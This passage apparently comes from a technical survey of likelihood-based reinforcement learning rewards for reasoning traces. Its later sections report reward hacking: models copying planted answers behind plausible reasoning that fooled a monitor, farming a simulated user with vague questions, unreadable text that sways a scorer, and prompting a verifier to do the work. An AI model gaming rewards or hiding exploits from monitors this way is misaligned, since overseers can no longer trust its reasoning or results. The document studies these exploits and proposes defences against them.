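The policy does control the length of the trace. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained 3B models on long answers, the reasoning almost disappeared. The table gives the average number of tokens in a trace after training, including formatting, so plain fine-tuning has a length of 5 even though it has no reasoning.

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
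|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 474 | 226 | 134 | 84 |
| Log-probability | 9 | 5 | 14 | 17 |
| Mean token probability | 9 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| JEPO | 34 | 14 | 15 | 17 |
| Probability | 470 | 225 | 59 | 17 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Mean token probability shortened the traces just as much, so the logarithm is not the only cause. Plain probability did not shorten the traces on proofs, but the models also learned nothing from it there. On Alpaca, where it did change the models, their traces shrank too. Models trained with JEPO kept slightly more reasoning on proofs, perhaps because its multi-sample bound penalises a failed trace less.

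On mathematics, log-probability training shortened the traces only at first. They then recovered, and in three of the four model-dataset pairings they ended up longer than before training. For example, Qwen's traces on DeepScaleR grew from 218 to 533 tokens. Training with a checker or with plain probability did not cause this initial drop in length.

To find out why, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems. They correlated the length of each trace with the score of the reference answer that followed it, both across all traces and within each problem.

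| Score and dataset | Pooled correlation | Average correlation within a problem | Trace length in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, proofs | Slightly positive | Clearly negative | Collapsed |
| Log-probability, MATH | Negative | Negative | Fell, then recovered |
| Probability, MATH | Slightly negative | Slightly positive | No dip |

The correlation within a problem matches what happened in training because group-relative advantages only compare traces for the same problem. The correlation pooled across problems can be misleading. Suppose one proof has a log-probability of about −300 after traces of about 300 tokens, and another has about −100 after traces of about 600. Across both problems, longer traces go with higher log-probabilities, even if the longer traces for each proof score worse than the shorter ones.

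Plain probability hides the effect because it compresses the differences between bad traces.

These correlations do not prove that length itself causes the harm. A model may write more when its reasoning has gone wrong, in which case cutting the trace short would not improve the answer.

### Attempts to keep the reasoning

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried several ways to stop the collapse in trace length, including a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model and a penalty for each token by which a trace fell short of a threshold, set between 100 and 500 tokens. They sized the length penalty to roughly cancel the reward the model had gained per token removed during the first 40 training steps. Both methods kept the traces long but made the reference answer less probable, so the models were writing reasoning that did not help them.

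In their third attempt, the warm start, they first fine-tuned the model to answer after its own reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning still shortened the reasoning, but its length settled at 100 to 200 tokens. Part of the original disadvantage therefore came from the model being unaccustomed to answering after a trace. The warm-started model still predicted no better than one trained with plain fine-tuning.

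Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest two explanations but have not proved either. The first is credit assignment. A long trace gets a single reward, so it takes many samples to identify which of its tokens helped, and useful long reasoning takes longer to learn than brevity. This could explain the dip and recovery on mathematics. However, they point out that it does not explain why plain probability produced no dip, and that if it were correct, the length penalties should have helped.

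The other explanation is that a model can reason within its layers while it works through a long answer. A short answer may have too few tokens for this, so the model would need a written reasoning trace. The proposed test uses datasets with answers of intermediate length.

Teacher forcing suggests a simpler version of the same idea. When the scorer predicts the second half of a proof, its input includes the correct first half, which is itself a chain of reasoning and already supplies much of the information a trace could provide. One test would be to reward only the prediction of a proof's opening lines, where the scorer has no earlier steps to use, and see whether the model keeps writing traces. Whichever explanation is right, reasoning can sometimes help with long answers, since Tang and colleagues' 8B and 70B models eventually beat fine-tuning on proofs.

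Rewards other than likelihood can also lead to collapse. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes training with a correctness reward, a bonus of weight 0.3 for short correct answers, and a much smaller penalty for long wrong ones. Every run with the penalty collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. GRPO's normalisation probably explains why such a small penalty was enough. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only through the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny difference into full-sized advantages. A likelihood reward that is slightly but consistently higher for short traces could have the same effect.

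### Why RLPR found almost no correlation

Yu and colleagues tested whether RLPR's reward, the mean token probability, depends on response length. They calculated a rank correlation between the two for each question. The correlations averaged −0.060 and were statistically significant for 8 per cent of the questions, and the researchers concluded that length has a negligible effect.

The 8 per cent figure is weak evidence, because Yu and colleagues appear to have used only eight responses per question. With so few, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.74 or below about -0.74 to be significant, and about 5 per cent of questions would meet that threshold by chance. The average correlation is more informative. If it covers the same 100 questions as their human labels, its standard error is about 0.04, which rules out a strong average correlation but not a weak one.

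The model and the task are the more likely reasons that Yu and colleagues' results differ from Kwiatkowski and colleagues'. The choice of reward cannot explain the difference, since mean token probability also led to a collapse on proofs. Yu and colleagues used responses from a model already trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and their questions had answers that people could mark right or wrong. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured a model without this training, for which a reasoning trace was often a hindrance. In their mathematics runs, length recovered as training went on, so the negative correlation may also have weakened there.

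The training methods also differed. Unlike RLPR, Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the gradient term that trains the answer, which let their models raise the reward without any reasoning. The two findings are therefore compatible. Length seems to be a minor problem for short answers from a model that already reasons well, but a serious one for long answers from a small model that does not.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting for length can create a new problem. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the scores of a learned reward model, minus a penalty for each token. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, neither its expressed confidence nor its accuracy changed. They recommend checking several features of the trained policy's text, not only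 the one that the correction targets. This advice also applies to likelihood rewards, although their experiment did not use one.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a more selective length penalty, applied according to how much each reasoning step raises the correct answer's average log-probability. This method can undervalue necessary steps, such as setting up an equation, that bring little immediate gain.

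### NOVER's length correction

*NOVER* adjusts the reward itself for the length of the trace. Before computing perplexity, it divides the average surprise per answer token by

N = 1 + log(number of tokens in the trace)

The formula's stated purpose is to reduce the length bias of perplexity. The table applies it to three traces that predict the reference answer equally well, with a surprise of 1 nat per token. The last column gives the surprise at which each trace would tie with the 100-token trace.

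| Trace length | N | Corrected perplexity | Surprise per token for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tokens | 3.20 | 1.37 | 0.57 nats |
| 100 tokens | 5.61 | 1.20 | 1.00 nats |
| 400 tokens | 6.99 | 1.15 | 1.25 nats |

Lower perplexity is better, so the formula rewards padding. A policy could add 300 tokens of filler to the 100-token trace and get a better score, as long as the filler did not raise the answer's surprise above 1.25 nats per token. At that limit, the filler would make a 50-token answer about 230,000 times less probable.

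NOVER rewards traces by rank, so even a small difference affects the reward. If eight traces predicted the answer equally well, the version that rewards every rank would give the longest trace a reward of 1 and the shortest 0.125.

NOVER also has an efficiency reward for traces that are both shorter and better than others in the group. This reward does not solve the problem because it uses the same corrected perplexity. The 100-token trace is shorter than the 400-token one but has a higher corrected perplexity, so neither receives the reward. The shorter trace would receive it only if the surprise fell below 0.80 nats per token.

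The correction does have the advantage of strongly discouraging collapse. A 9-token trace would have to cut the surprise to 0.57 nats per token just to match the 100-token one.

*NOVER* reports in its ablations that, with only the formatting and perplexity rewards, some runs produced endless, garbled traces and others produced almost none, such as a single keyword naming the subject of the question. The complete method trained stably for more than 200,000 steps, so padding did not get out of control, but a cap on response length and a penalty for drifting from the original model also limited padding. The ablations did not remove the length correction, so they do not show whether it helped. A direct test would be to add filler to finished traces and see whether their reward rises.

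### Conversations with the wrong person

The best evidence on style comes from a control in STaR-GATE, which trained a model to ask users about their preferences. Andukuri and colleagues scored each reference answer after a conversation with the user it was written for and after one about the same task with a different user. They used ten simulated conversations for each of 500 task-persona pairs held out from training.

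The reference answer became more probable with each round of training in both conditions, though it remained much less probable after conversations with the wrong user. The scorer was frozen, so the conversations must have changed in a way that helped it predict answers written for other people.

Andukuri and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the personas. June owns a bistro and likes art and music, while Reece enjoys vintage jazz and is learning to cook, so questions that draw out June's interests may also help to predict Reece's answer. Another explanation is that a friendly conversation about someone's hobbies may lead the scorer to assign a higher likelihood to any reply written in a personal style, whoever the user is. The reference answer for Zara, for example, begins "Hello Zara" and relates nearly every piece of advice to her life.

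With an ideal scorer, neither explanation would work. Its initial probabilities would already reflect both the style of the references and the interests that users tend to share. For any fixed conversation z, the average gain over reference answers for randomly chosen users would be

−D[ p(a | x) ‖ p(a | x, z) ]

which is never positive. In the earlier steakhouse example, a "yes" lowers the log-probability of a randomly chosen user's diet by 0.62 bits on average, and a "no" lowers it by 0.13. More revealing conversations would usually make the wrong user's answer less probable, not more. The rise that Andukuri and colleagues found is therefore a sign of a calibration gap, whether the scorer was learning about style or about the typical interests of personas invented by GPT-4.

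The distinction still matters for training. If overlapping interests cause the rise, as the paper suggests, the policy is at least asking about the right subjects, whereas if style causes it, the policy may only be setting a tone. The existing data could help separate the two explanations, since a researcher could count how many interests are shared in each of the 90 mismatched pairs formed by the ten test personas. For pairs with no shared interests, the rise should disappear if overlap is the cause and remain if style is. Another test would be to score different parts of the reference separately, because overlap should mainly raise the likelihood of words such as "jazz" and "cooking", while style should raise the likelihood of the greeting and the general phrasing.

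### Subtracting a mismatched score

Andukuri and colleagues used the mismatched score only as a check. Subtracting it from the reward would remove any effect that a conversation has on the likelihood of every user's reference answer, such as the effect of a friendlier tone, a more familiar layout or a longer context. It would not remove the effect of hints that give away a particular user's answer, because those hints do not make other users' answers more likely.

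The obvious way to do this would not work with group-relative training. If the trainer scores the reference after one conversation with the wrong user and subtracts the result from every trace in the group, the subtraction cancels, just as it does for the score without a trace. The trainer has to keep the trace and change the reference answer instead. Let g(a, z) be the likelihood gain of reference a from trace z. The reward is then

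g(a, z) − average of g(a′, z) over other users' references a′

The recipe example shows the effect for a user with no dietary restrictions. As before, small talk raises the probability of the chatty style from 0.1 to 0.8.

| Exchange | Gain on the user's reference | Average gain on the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | +3 bits | +3 bits | 0 |
| User says yes to the steakhouse | +1.49 bits | −1.32 bits | 2.81 bits |

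Small talk now earns nothing, but the steakhouse question earns more than the 1.49 bits it is worth, because the reward also counts the fall in the other users' references. A different average corrects this. The trainer converts the gains back into probability ratios, averages them over all N references including the user's own, and takes the logarithm afterwards:

g(a, z) − log₂ [ (1/N) Σ_n 2^g(a_n, z) ]

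This gives 0 bits for small talk and 1.49 bits for the steakhouse question. The form is standard in contrastive learning. If the other references are random draws for the same task, its average cannot exceed the true mutual information, however poorly calibrated the scorer is. But no trace can score above log₂ N bits, which is 2 bits with four references. Once a trace clearly identifies the right reference, further details add almost nothing to its score.

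Some existing methods make similar comparisons. The random-chapter penalty in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, part of a reward for story planning, also keeps the trace and changes the reference. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) uses wrong answers to the same mathematics question. It scores each reasoning step by its gain on the correct answer minus its average gain on four plausible wrong ones, so a step that only makes the model more likely to state some number scores low.

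They labelled 80,000 solutions this way and used them to train a 4B model to grade reasoning steps. The model scored 58.8 on PRMBench, a test for such graders, compared with 38.8 for a grader trained on labels from repeated sampling. Labelling also took 84 per cent less time. These results are encouraging, but the grader only chooses between finished solutions, whereas a policy trained on the same reward could learn to exploit it.

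*UpSkill* (2026) trains a policy with a contrastive reward. The model receives one of several "skill" labels and earns a reward for text that is more probable under that label than on average across all the labels. The reward scores the model's own text rather than a reference answer, so the paper shows how to use a contrastive reward in policy training but not whether it would improve the questions a model asks users.

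### Different wording and different prompts

Even when a trace leads to a correct answer, the reward depends on the wording of the reference answer. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) examined tokens that the scorer gave a probability below 0.01, usually because of their style or formatting. The log-probability of such a token can vary between about −4 and −25 from one trace to another, although its probability barely changes. One unexpected synonym can therefore affect the reward more than real differences in reasoning do. Averaging token probabilities instead of log-probabilities avoids these swings.

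Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *DARL* that RLPR still teaches models to overfit to the wording of the reference. They had another model reword the reference answers, checked 2,000 of the new versions by hand, and found all of them valid. During training, both the original and reworded answers became more probable with DARL than with RLPR. Because both rose, this may reflect a generally better model, and the gap in probability between originals and rewordings would be a clearer measure of overfitting.

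DARL adds a bonus when the policy's own answer is slightly less probable than the reference after the same trace. By default the bonus has a weight of 0.01, and the gap may be at most a tenth of the reference's score, so the bonus never exceeds 0.001. It can only matter when the traces in a group have almost equal rewards.

DARL's bonus raised the average score on three benchmarks from 59.2 to 62.6. Much of this gain came from HumanEval+, where the model solved nine more of the 164 programming problems. The average was 60.2 with a weight of 0.05 and 61.3 with a weight of 0.10, an irregular pattern that suggests some of the gain is noise. DARL's headline lead of 9.5 points over RLPR on seven general benchmarks is also misleading. DARL scored 6.4 points higher than RLPR on the three ablation benchmarks even without the bonus, when the two rewards should be nearly the same.

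The wording of the prompt also matters. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with three prompt templates, using both RLPR and VeriFree. RLPR performed about equally well with all three, but VeriFree's average score dropped by 8.0 points at step 400 with its own template. In their main experiment with a 7B model, though, that template worked better for VeriFree than RLPR's did. VeriFree therefore seems sensitive to the template, but no template is clearly worse for it. The comparison also comes from RLPR's developers, and the two methods differ in more than the reward. Lee and colleagues reduce this kind of sensitivity by averaging scores over several templates.

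### Giving some tokens more weight

In a long reference, most tokens hardly depend on the reasoning. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a model revises a paragraph from a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. One trace correctly worked out that a section had moved and planned the changes, while another gave up. The total log-probability of the reference was higher with the trace that gave up, mainly because of the token "2". Only three tokens in the reference varied much between traces. Xu and colleagues estimate from inspecting their datasets that such tokens typically make up about 2 to 3 per cent of a reference.

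Averaging over the whole reference dilutes the effect of these tokens. Suppose a good trace raises the probability of three tokens by 0.3 each, and every other token varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a 100-token reference, the average rises by 1.8 times the standard deviation of the noise in that average. In a 1,000-token reference with the same three informative tokens, it rises by only 0.6 times.

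Their reward therefore gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies more across the traces in a group. It also clips probabilities above about 0.85 and below about 0.05. An unusual synonym that is improbable after every trace then has little influence, which is an advantage over weighting tokens by how improbable they were without a trace.

In a simulation, the weighted reward tracked the informative tokens better than either average probability or average log-probability. But the simulation assumes that the tokens whose probability varies most are the informative ones, and style can also cause variation. If some conversations in a group are chatty and others are not, the probability of a greeting such as "Hello Zara" will differ between them, and the method will give the greeting more weight. Reweighting helps when style is constant across the group, but it can make style effects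 worse when the policy can change its style.

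## Failure reports: how the reward is exploited, and defences

Padding, shrinking reasoning and style matching raise the likelihood reward by exploiting the scorer's errors. Other exploits need different defences because they work even when the scorer makes no error. They rely on flaws in the simulated user or in what the policy saw before it wrote the trace.

### Vague questions to an over-helpful user

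τ-Bench's standard simulated customer is instructed to reveal information gradually. In preliminary training runs with this simulator, Deng and colleagues' clarifier quickly settled on repeatedly asking whether the customer had anything to add. The simulator responded to each such question by revealing the next part of the hidden goal, which produced high rewards. This strategy led to unnatural loops of dialogue and failed in more complex scenarios, where the agent needed particular details.

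The replies did contain the goal, so the rewards were not a scoring error. In the recipe example, a simulated user who answers "Anything else?" with "I'm vegetarian" gives the policy the full 2 bits, while a careful question that halves the possible diets gets 1 bit. A perfectly calibrated scorer would give the same rewards, so the remedy has to change the simulated user.

The strict simulator's prompt therefore tells it to answer generic questions with "No, that's all" or a request to be more specific. The prompt also tells it to reply "Who are you talking to?" if the clarifier copies placeholder text from its own instructions instead of writing a question.

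This defence depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as vague. A question that asks for the order number, new size, colour and payment method at once is specific, but it would probably reveal most of the goal. The clarifier is prompted to ask one concise question, but the reward doesn't enforce this. The simulator can also be too strict. It trains the policy never to ask "Is there anything else I should know?", though many real customers would give a useful answer.

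Deng and colleagues give no figures for the farming, so its severity is unclear. They also tested the trained clarifier with the standard simulator, which still gives information in response to vague questions, so this test would not have exposed any farming that survived training. A better test would use several simulators that respond differently, or real people, whose replies Deng and colleagues expect to be noisier and less complete.

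### Traces that give away the answer

If a trace contains the reference answer, the scorer can assign that answer a high likelihood simply by copying it from the trace. Whether this counts as an exploit depends on what information the policy had when it generated the trace.

The log-probability reward penalises blind guesses by a policy that has not seen the reference answer. In the earlier example with four equally likely diets, a trace that commits to the correct diet gains 1.96 bits, and one that commits to a wrong diet loses 4.64. Naming a diet therefore raises the expected reward only if the policy is right more than about 70 per cent of the time, and a policy that reliable has usually worked out the answer rather than guessed. The plain probability reward does not penalise blind guesses in this way.

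A policy that has seen the reference gains 1.96 bits, whatever else it writes. It can see the reference by accident if the training data contain the answer. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted the correct answers to mathematics questions in the prompts, disguised as problem numbers. Their models learned to copy the answers while writing plausible-looking reasoning. In one run, planting answers in about a quarter of the data was enough to teach the model to do this. The researchers used a right-or-wrong reward, but a likelihood reward would create the same incentive, since the policy could repeat the planted answer in its trace.

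Swapping the planted answer for a wrong one revealed the copying. A model that succeeds with the correct number in the prompt and fails with a wrong one is relying on the number. This is a good test for any dataset with a suspected leak, but the developer has to know where the leak might be.

Other methods show a model the answer on purpose, as the coupled variational method does under its divergence penalty. In *GeneralThinker*, the policy writes its reasoning without seeing the answer, but the trainer compares each token's probability under a prompt that contains the answer with its probability under the original model and prompt. Tokens that the answer makes more likely receive extra credit. A token that states the answer is likely to get this credit, and *GeneralThinker* lists such "answer-revealing cues" among its limitations, as a risk and not as something seen in training. The harm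 should be small, because the adjustment can change a token's advantage by at most a tenth at the recommended setting.

### Corrections for leaked answers

Researchers who evaluate written explanations encountered this problem before likelihood rewards became common. They tried to measure how much an explanation helps a second model predict an answer, and found that explanations often contain the answer.

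Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used a small model, T5-Base, as a simulator that predicts another model's output. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. They then measure how much the explanation improves the simulator's accuracy within the leaking group and within the non-leaking group, and average the two results:

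LAS = ½ (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

If 900 leaking explanations raise accuracy by 10 points and 100 non-leaking ones lower it by 20, the ordinary average is a gain of 7 points. The adjusted score is −5 because it weights the two groups equally. Hase and colleagues count correct predictions instead of using probabilities because T5's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

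An explanation that leaks the answer isn't necessarily bad, since a good explanation usually reaches a conclusion. By this test, about 85 per cent of human explanations leaked the answer in a set of common-sense questions, and about 97 per cent did in a set on whether one sentence follows from another. Human ratings are also a poor defence, because the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave the answer away.

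Hase and colleagues also trained a model on something very close to a likelihood reward. With e for the explanation and y for the output it explains, the reward was

α · p(y | x, e) − (1 − α) · p(y | e)

The first term rewards an explanation that makes the output predictable, and the second penalises one that makes it predictable even without the question. Reinforcement learning on this reward was unstable. A version that passed gradients through the simulator did better, and in one case reduced the share of explanations that leaked from 86 to 75 per cent, but only one of its four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant.

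In principle, the penalty could also remove the reward for correct reasoning. The trace "half of 2 is 1, and 2 + 1 = 3" answers the robe question, but a reader could find the 3 in it without knowing the question. If the simulator predicted "3 bolts" equally well with and without the question, equal weights would cancel the trace's whole reward.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, instead compare each explanation with an empty one that merely restates the question and answer as a sentence. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." If b is this sentence and r is the real explanation, the score is

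REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

where g and g′ are two models fine-tuned to predict the answer, with and without r. An explanation that adds nothing to the restatement should score about zero.

The difficulty is that b already contains the answer. If g′ can extract it from b, its uncertainty about the answer is near zero before it receives the explanation, so even an excellent explanation can barely reduce it. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The table compares four kinds of explanation. The uncorrected gain is the rise in the answer's log-probability under a fine-tuned T5 model.

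| Measure | Relevant facts | Facts plus the answer | Question and answer restated | "The answer is True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected gain | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Without a correction, a bare statement of the answer scores more than five times as high as the facts that support it. Its score of 0.673 is close to 0.69 nats, the maximum for a balanced true-or-false question. LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks the answer, because the non-leaking group is empty. REV gives the bare statement its highest score, though it ranked the same kinds of explanation sensibly on multiple-choice questions whose options change each time.

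RORA removes leaks in three steps. It first trains a very small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and finds the words that model relies on. These words are likely to be giveaways, because the model is deliberately too weak to reason. A second model then rewrites only those words to suit each possible answer, which produces explanations with the right facts and a false giveaway. Finally, the evaluation model trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in one version but not in the others, so the giveaways stop being useful. The score is the remaining gain over a model that sees only the question.

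Jiang and colleagues also scored explanations by four language models that had been given the question and its answer. The correction reduced the gain for GPT-4's explanations from 0.501 to 0.283, while the gain for the human-written facts barely changed. Much of the gain from explanations written with the answer in view therefore seems to come from leaks. The uncorrected gain still ranked the four models in the same order as human judges did. Leakage thus distorted the size of the scores more than the ranking, but these models were not being optimised for the score, whereas a policy in training would be.

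RORA is the best of these corrections for evaluating finished text, but it would be harder to use as a reward. It needs a fitted evaluator for each dataset, and a policy could learn to hint at the answer in ways the small model was not trained on. It also does not check whether the facts are true. REV transfers badly to group-relative training because its second term is the same for every trace and cancels, while its first term gives every trace a near-perfect score if the evaluator can recover the answer from b. For a likelihood reward, hiding the reference from the policy is simpler and safer than correcting for leaks afterwards.

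### Text that only a model can read

A trace could also move the scorer without telling a person anything. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, showed that such text exists. They took 100 ordinary prompts, sampled 100 outputs for each from the model Vicuna 7B, and searched for another string of tokens that made those outputs as probable as possible. The search maximises

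Σ_i log p(d_i | prompt)

where d_i are the sampled outputs. This is the log-probability reward with the outputs as reference answers and the prompt in place of the trace.

The resulting strings were mostly garbled, but they reproduced the effect of the original prompts well. In 92 per cent of cases, the best basic version of the search came closer to the original than a readable reconstruction by GPT-4 did. Adding a penalty for unnatural text weakened the effect but did not remove it, lowering the figure to 81 per cent.

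This is evidence that the reward permits unreadable traces, but not that training will produce them. The search had access to the outputs and could change any token directly, whereas a policy starts from fluent text, usually has not seen the reference, and is often penalised for drifting from the original model. Many of the strings also contained recognisable fragments of the original words, so they still had some content. On this evidence, unreadable traces remain a predicted exploit, most plausible in long training runs with a weak drift penalty.

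The natural defence is a second scorer that the policy never trained against. If the reward rises under the training scorer but not the second, the policy has probably found a quirk of the first. Melamed and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this defence will not always work. They gave garbled prompts made for Vicuna to 14 models, including Vicuna itself, and had GPT-4 judge the responses. On 13 of the 14, more than half the responses received the highest mark, and Gemini Pro did slightly better than Vicuna.

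In the Pythia family, whose models share the same training data and differ only in size, prompts made for large models transferred well to small ones, but transfer from small to large was weaker. A second scorer should therefore be larger than the first if possible, and ideally from another family. This does not guarantee protection, because *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier work in which machine-made prompts transferred to much larger models.

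Other tests alter the text. Replacing random tokens harmed the garbled prompts more than natural ones in every model family that Melamed and colleagues tried. This suggests rewording a trace and scoring it again, since a gain that depends on a few odd tokens should mostly disappear. Shuffling the tokens is less useful because its effect varied with the model family. A developer could also examine the scorer's middle layers. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that machine-made and natural prompts diverge in the middle layers of instruction-tuned models and converge again in the last few. A difference may therefore show up in the middle layers that doesn't appear in the final probabilities, though this would need testing on traces from a trained policy before anyone relied on it.

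### Frozen and moving scorers

A frozen scorer cannot learn the reference answers. But as training changes how the policy reasons, the policy's traces can become less and less like anything the scorer would generate. *NOVER* calls the result the "curse of proxy", where the policy can exploit the flaws in an imprecise proxy for the real goal.

This exploit appears in *NOVER*'s ablations as garbled and near-empty traces. Synchronising the scorer with the policy helped a lot, but some runs still ended in garbled text. Adding the efficiency reward and a gate on the rewards let runs partly recover, but they later failed again. Training became stable when all the parts were used together.

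At *NOVER*'s rate of synchronisation, the starting model's share of the scorer falls below half after about 700 steps, so the scorer follows the policy with a lag. The gate withholds the perplexity and efficiency rewards from any trace that breaks the required format, so a malformed trace gets nothing. Without the gate, a malformed trace that ranked first on perplexity could earn 1 point, as much as a well-formed trace that earned only the formatting reward.

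These runs show that the exploit occurs in training, but not that an outdated scorer caused it. *NOVER*'s length correction favours padding under any scorer, which could also explain the overlong traces. The runs also added the gate and the efficiency reward together, so their separate effects are unknown. Frozen scorers have worked elsewhere, including in Gurung and Lapata's training on novels, so the risk that they become outdated is worth monitoring but isn't a reason to avoid them.

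When the policy is also the scorer, the reward can rise because the model has learned the answers. *NOVER* argues that such a model is not grading its own work, because the reference answer comes from outside the model. This is only partly convincing, because the policy's weights still determine the reference's probability after each trace, even though the policy cannot change the reference itself.

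A rise in reward shared by every trace in a group cancels out, so at first it makes the training curve misleading but doesn't misdirect the updates. Later, if the scorer has memorized an answer, every trace scores close to the maximum, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and GRPO's normalization scales them up as if they were meaningful. Methods that also train the model on the reference answer are the most exposed to this problem. The 3B models whose reasoning disappeared on long answers kept getting better at predicting the references, which is the pattern this exploit would produce.

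The simplest check is whether the reference's score without the trace rises along with the reward, which Deng and colleagues' training curves allow readers to see. Another is to rescore traces from different stages of training with one frozen model, which shows whether the traces themselves have improved. As a defence, Deng and colleagues block gradients through the reward and train only on the clarifier's own output, so their scorer never trains directly on the goal.

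### Checking outcomes

The most direct defence is to test whether the policy answers correctly or completes the task, because most exploits raise the reward without improving results. The test works best on new questions and with new simulated users. Models that copied planted answers would have passed it under training conditions, since their answers were correct.

A verifier model can also fail. When *NOVER* trained a policy against a specialised verifier, the policy learned to sketch the first steps of a solution and prompt the verifier to finish the calculation. The verifier then solved the problem itself and rewarded the policy for it. Tests that a program can run are safer, but the likelihood reward is most useful for tasks that lack them.

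### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues developed a test to detect reasoning that only appears to produce the answer. They cut a reasoning trace at several points, force the model to answer immediately at each one, and plot the average reward against the share of the trace kept. The score is the area under this curve. If the model starts to earn the reward after 20 per cent of its reasoning, the area is 0.8, and if it needs 90 per cent, the area is 0.1. A trace counts as suspicious if its area exceeds the average for the model before training.

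The truncation test was compared with a monitor, a much larger model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. Success was measured by F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that were exploits with the share of exploits that were flagged. For a 3B model that had learned to copy planted answers, the truncation test reached nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In programming, the test scored about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. The monitor did badly because the written reasoning justified the copied solution convincingly.

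The truncation test did less well in a later comparison. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured an F1 of about 0.6 for the test on programming and on multiple-choice logic questions, against about 0.8 for their own method. Their method computes how each trace would change the model's weights, sorts the traces into two clusters accordingly, and has a reviewer inspect 16 examples from each cluster. It therefore uses some labelled evidence, which the truncation test does not. Their method also works less well when more than 90% of traces are exploits. The lead developer of the truncation test co-wrote the paper, so the comparison is probably fair.

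Both studies used right-or-wrong rewards, but the truncation test suits a likelihood reward well. A trainer can score the reference answer after each partial trace without generating any answers, much as IGPO does after each search. If the likelihood is already high before any reasoning, that suggests the scorer has learned the answer or the prompt contains it. The test would miss a trace that states a leaked answer only in its last sentence, because the likelihood would rise as it does with honest reasoning. It would also miss vague questions to an over-helpful user, since the replies do supply the information.

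An early answer does not prove cheating, because a model may solve an easy problem before it writes anything and then reason at length anyway, which inflates the score. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on questions known to contain no loophole. Multiple-choice questions are also a difficult case, because the model can guess from the options and use the reasoning to justify its guess.

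Using the truncation score as a training penalty might make it ineffective. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that a policy would learn to delay the exploit until its reasoning was complete, but they did not test this. More encouragingly, when Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues rewarded causal importance, a closely related measure, the reasoning also became easier for another model to follow. However, their tasks contained no planted loophole, so there was less for the policy to conceal. Until someone trains against the truncation score on data with a known leak, it is safer to use it only for monitoring.
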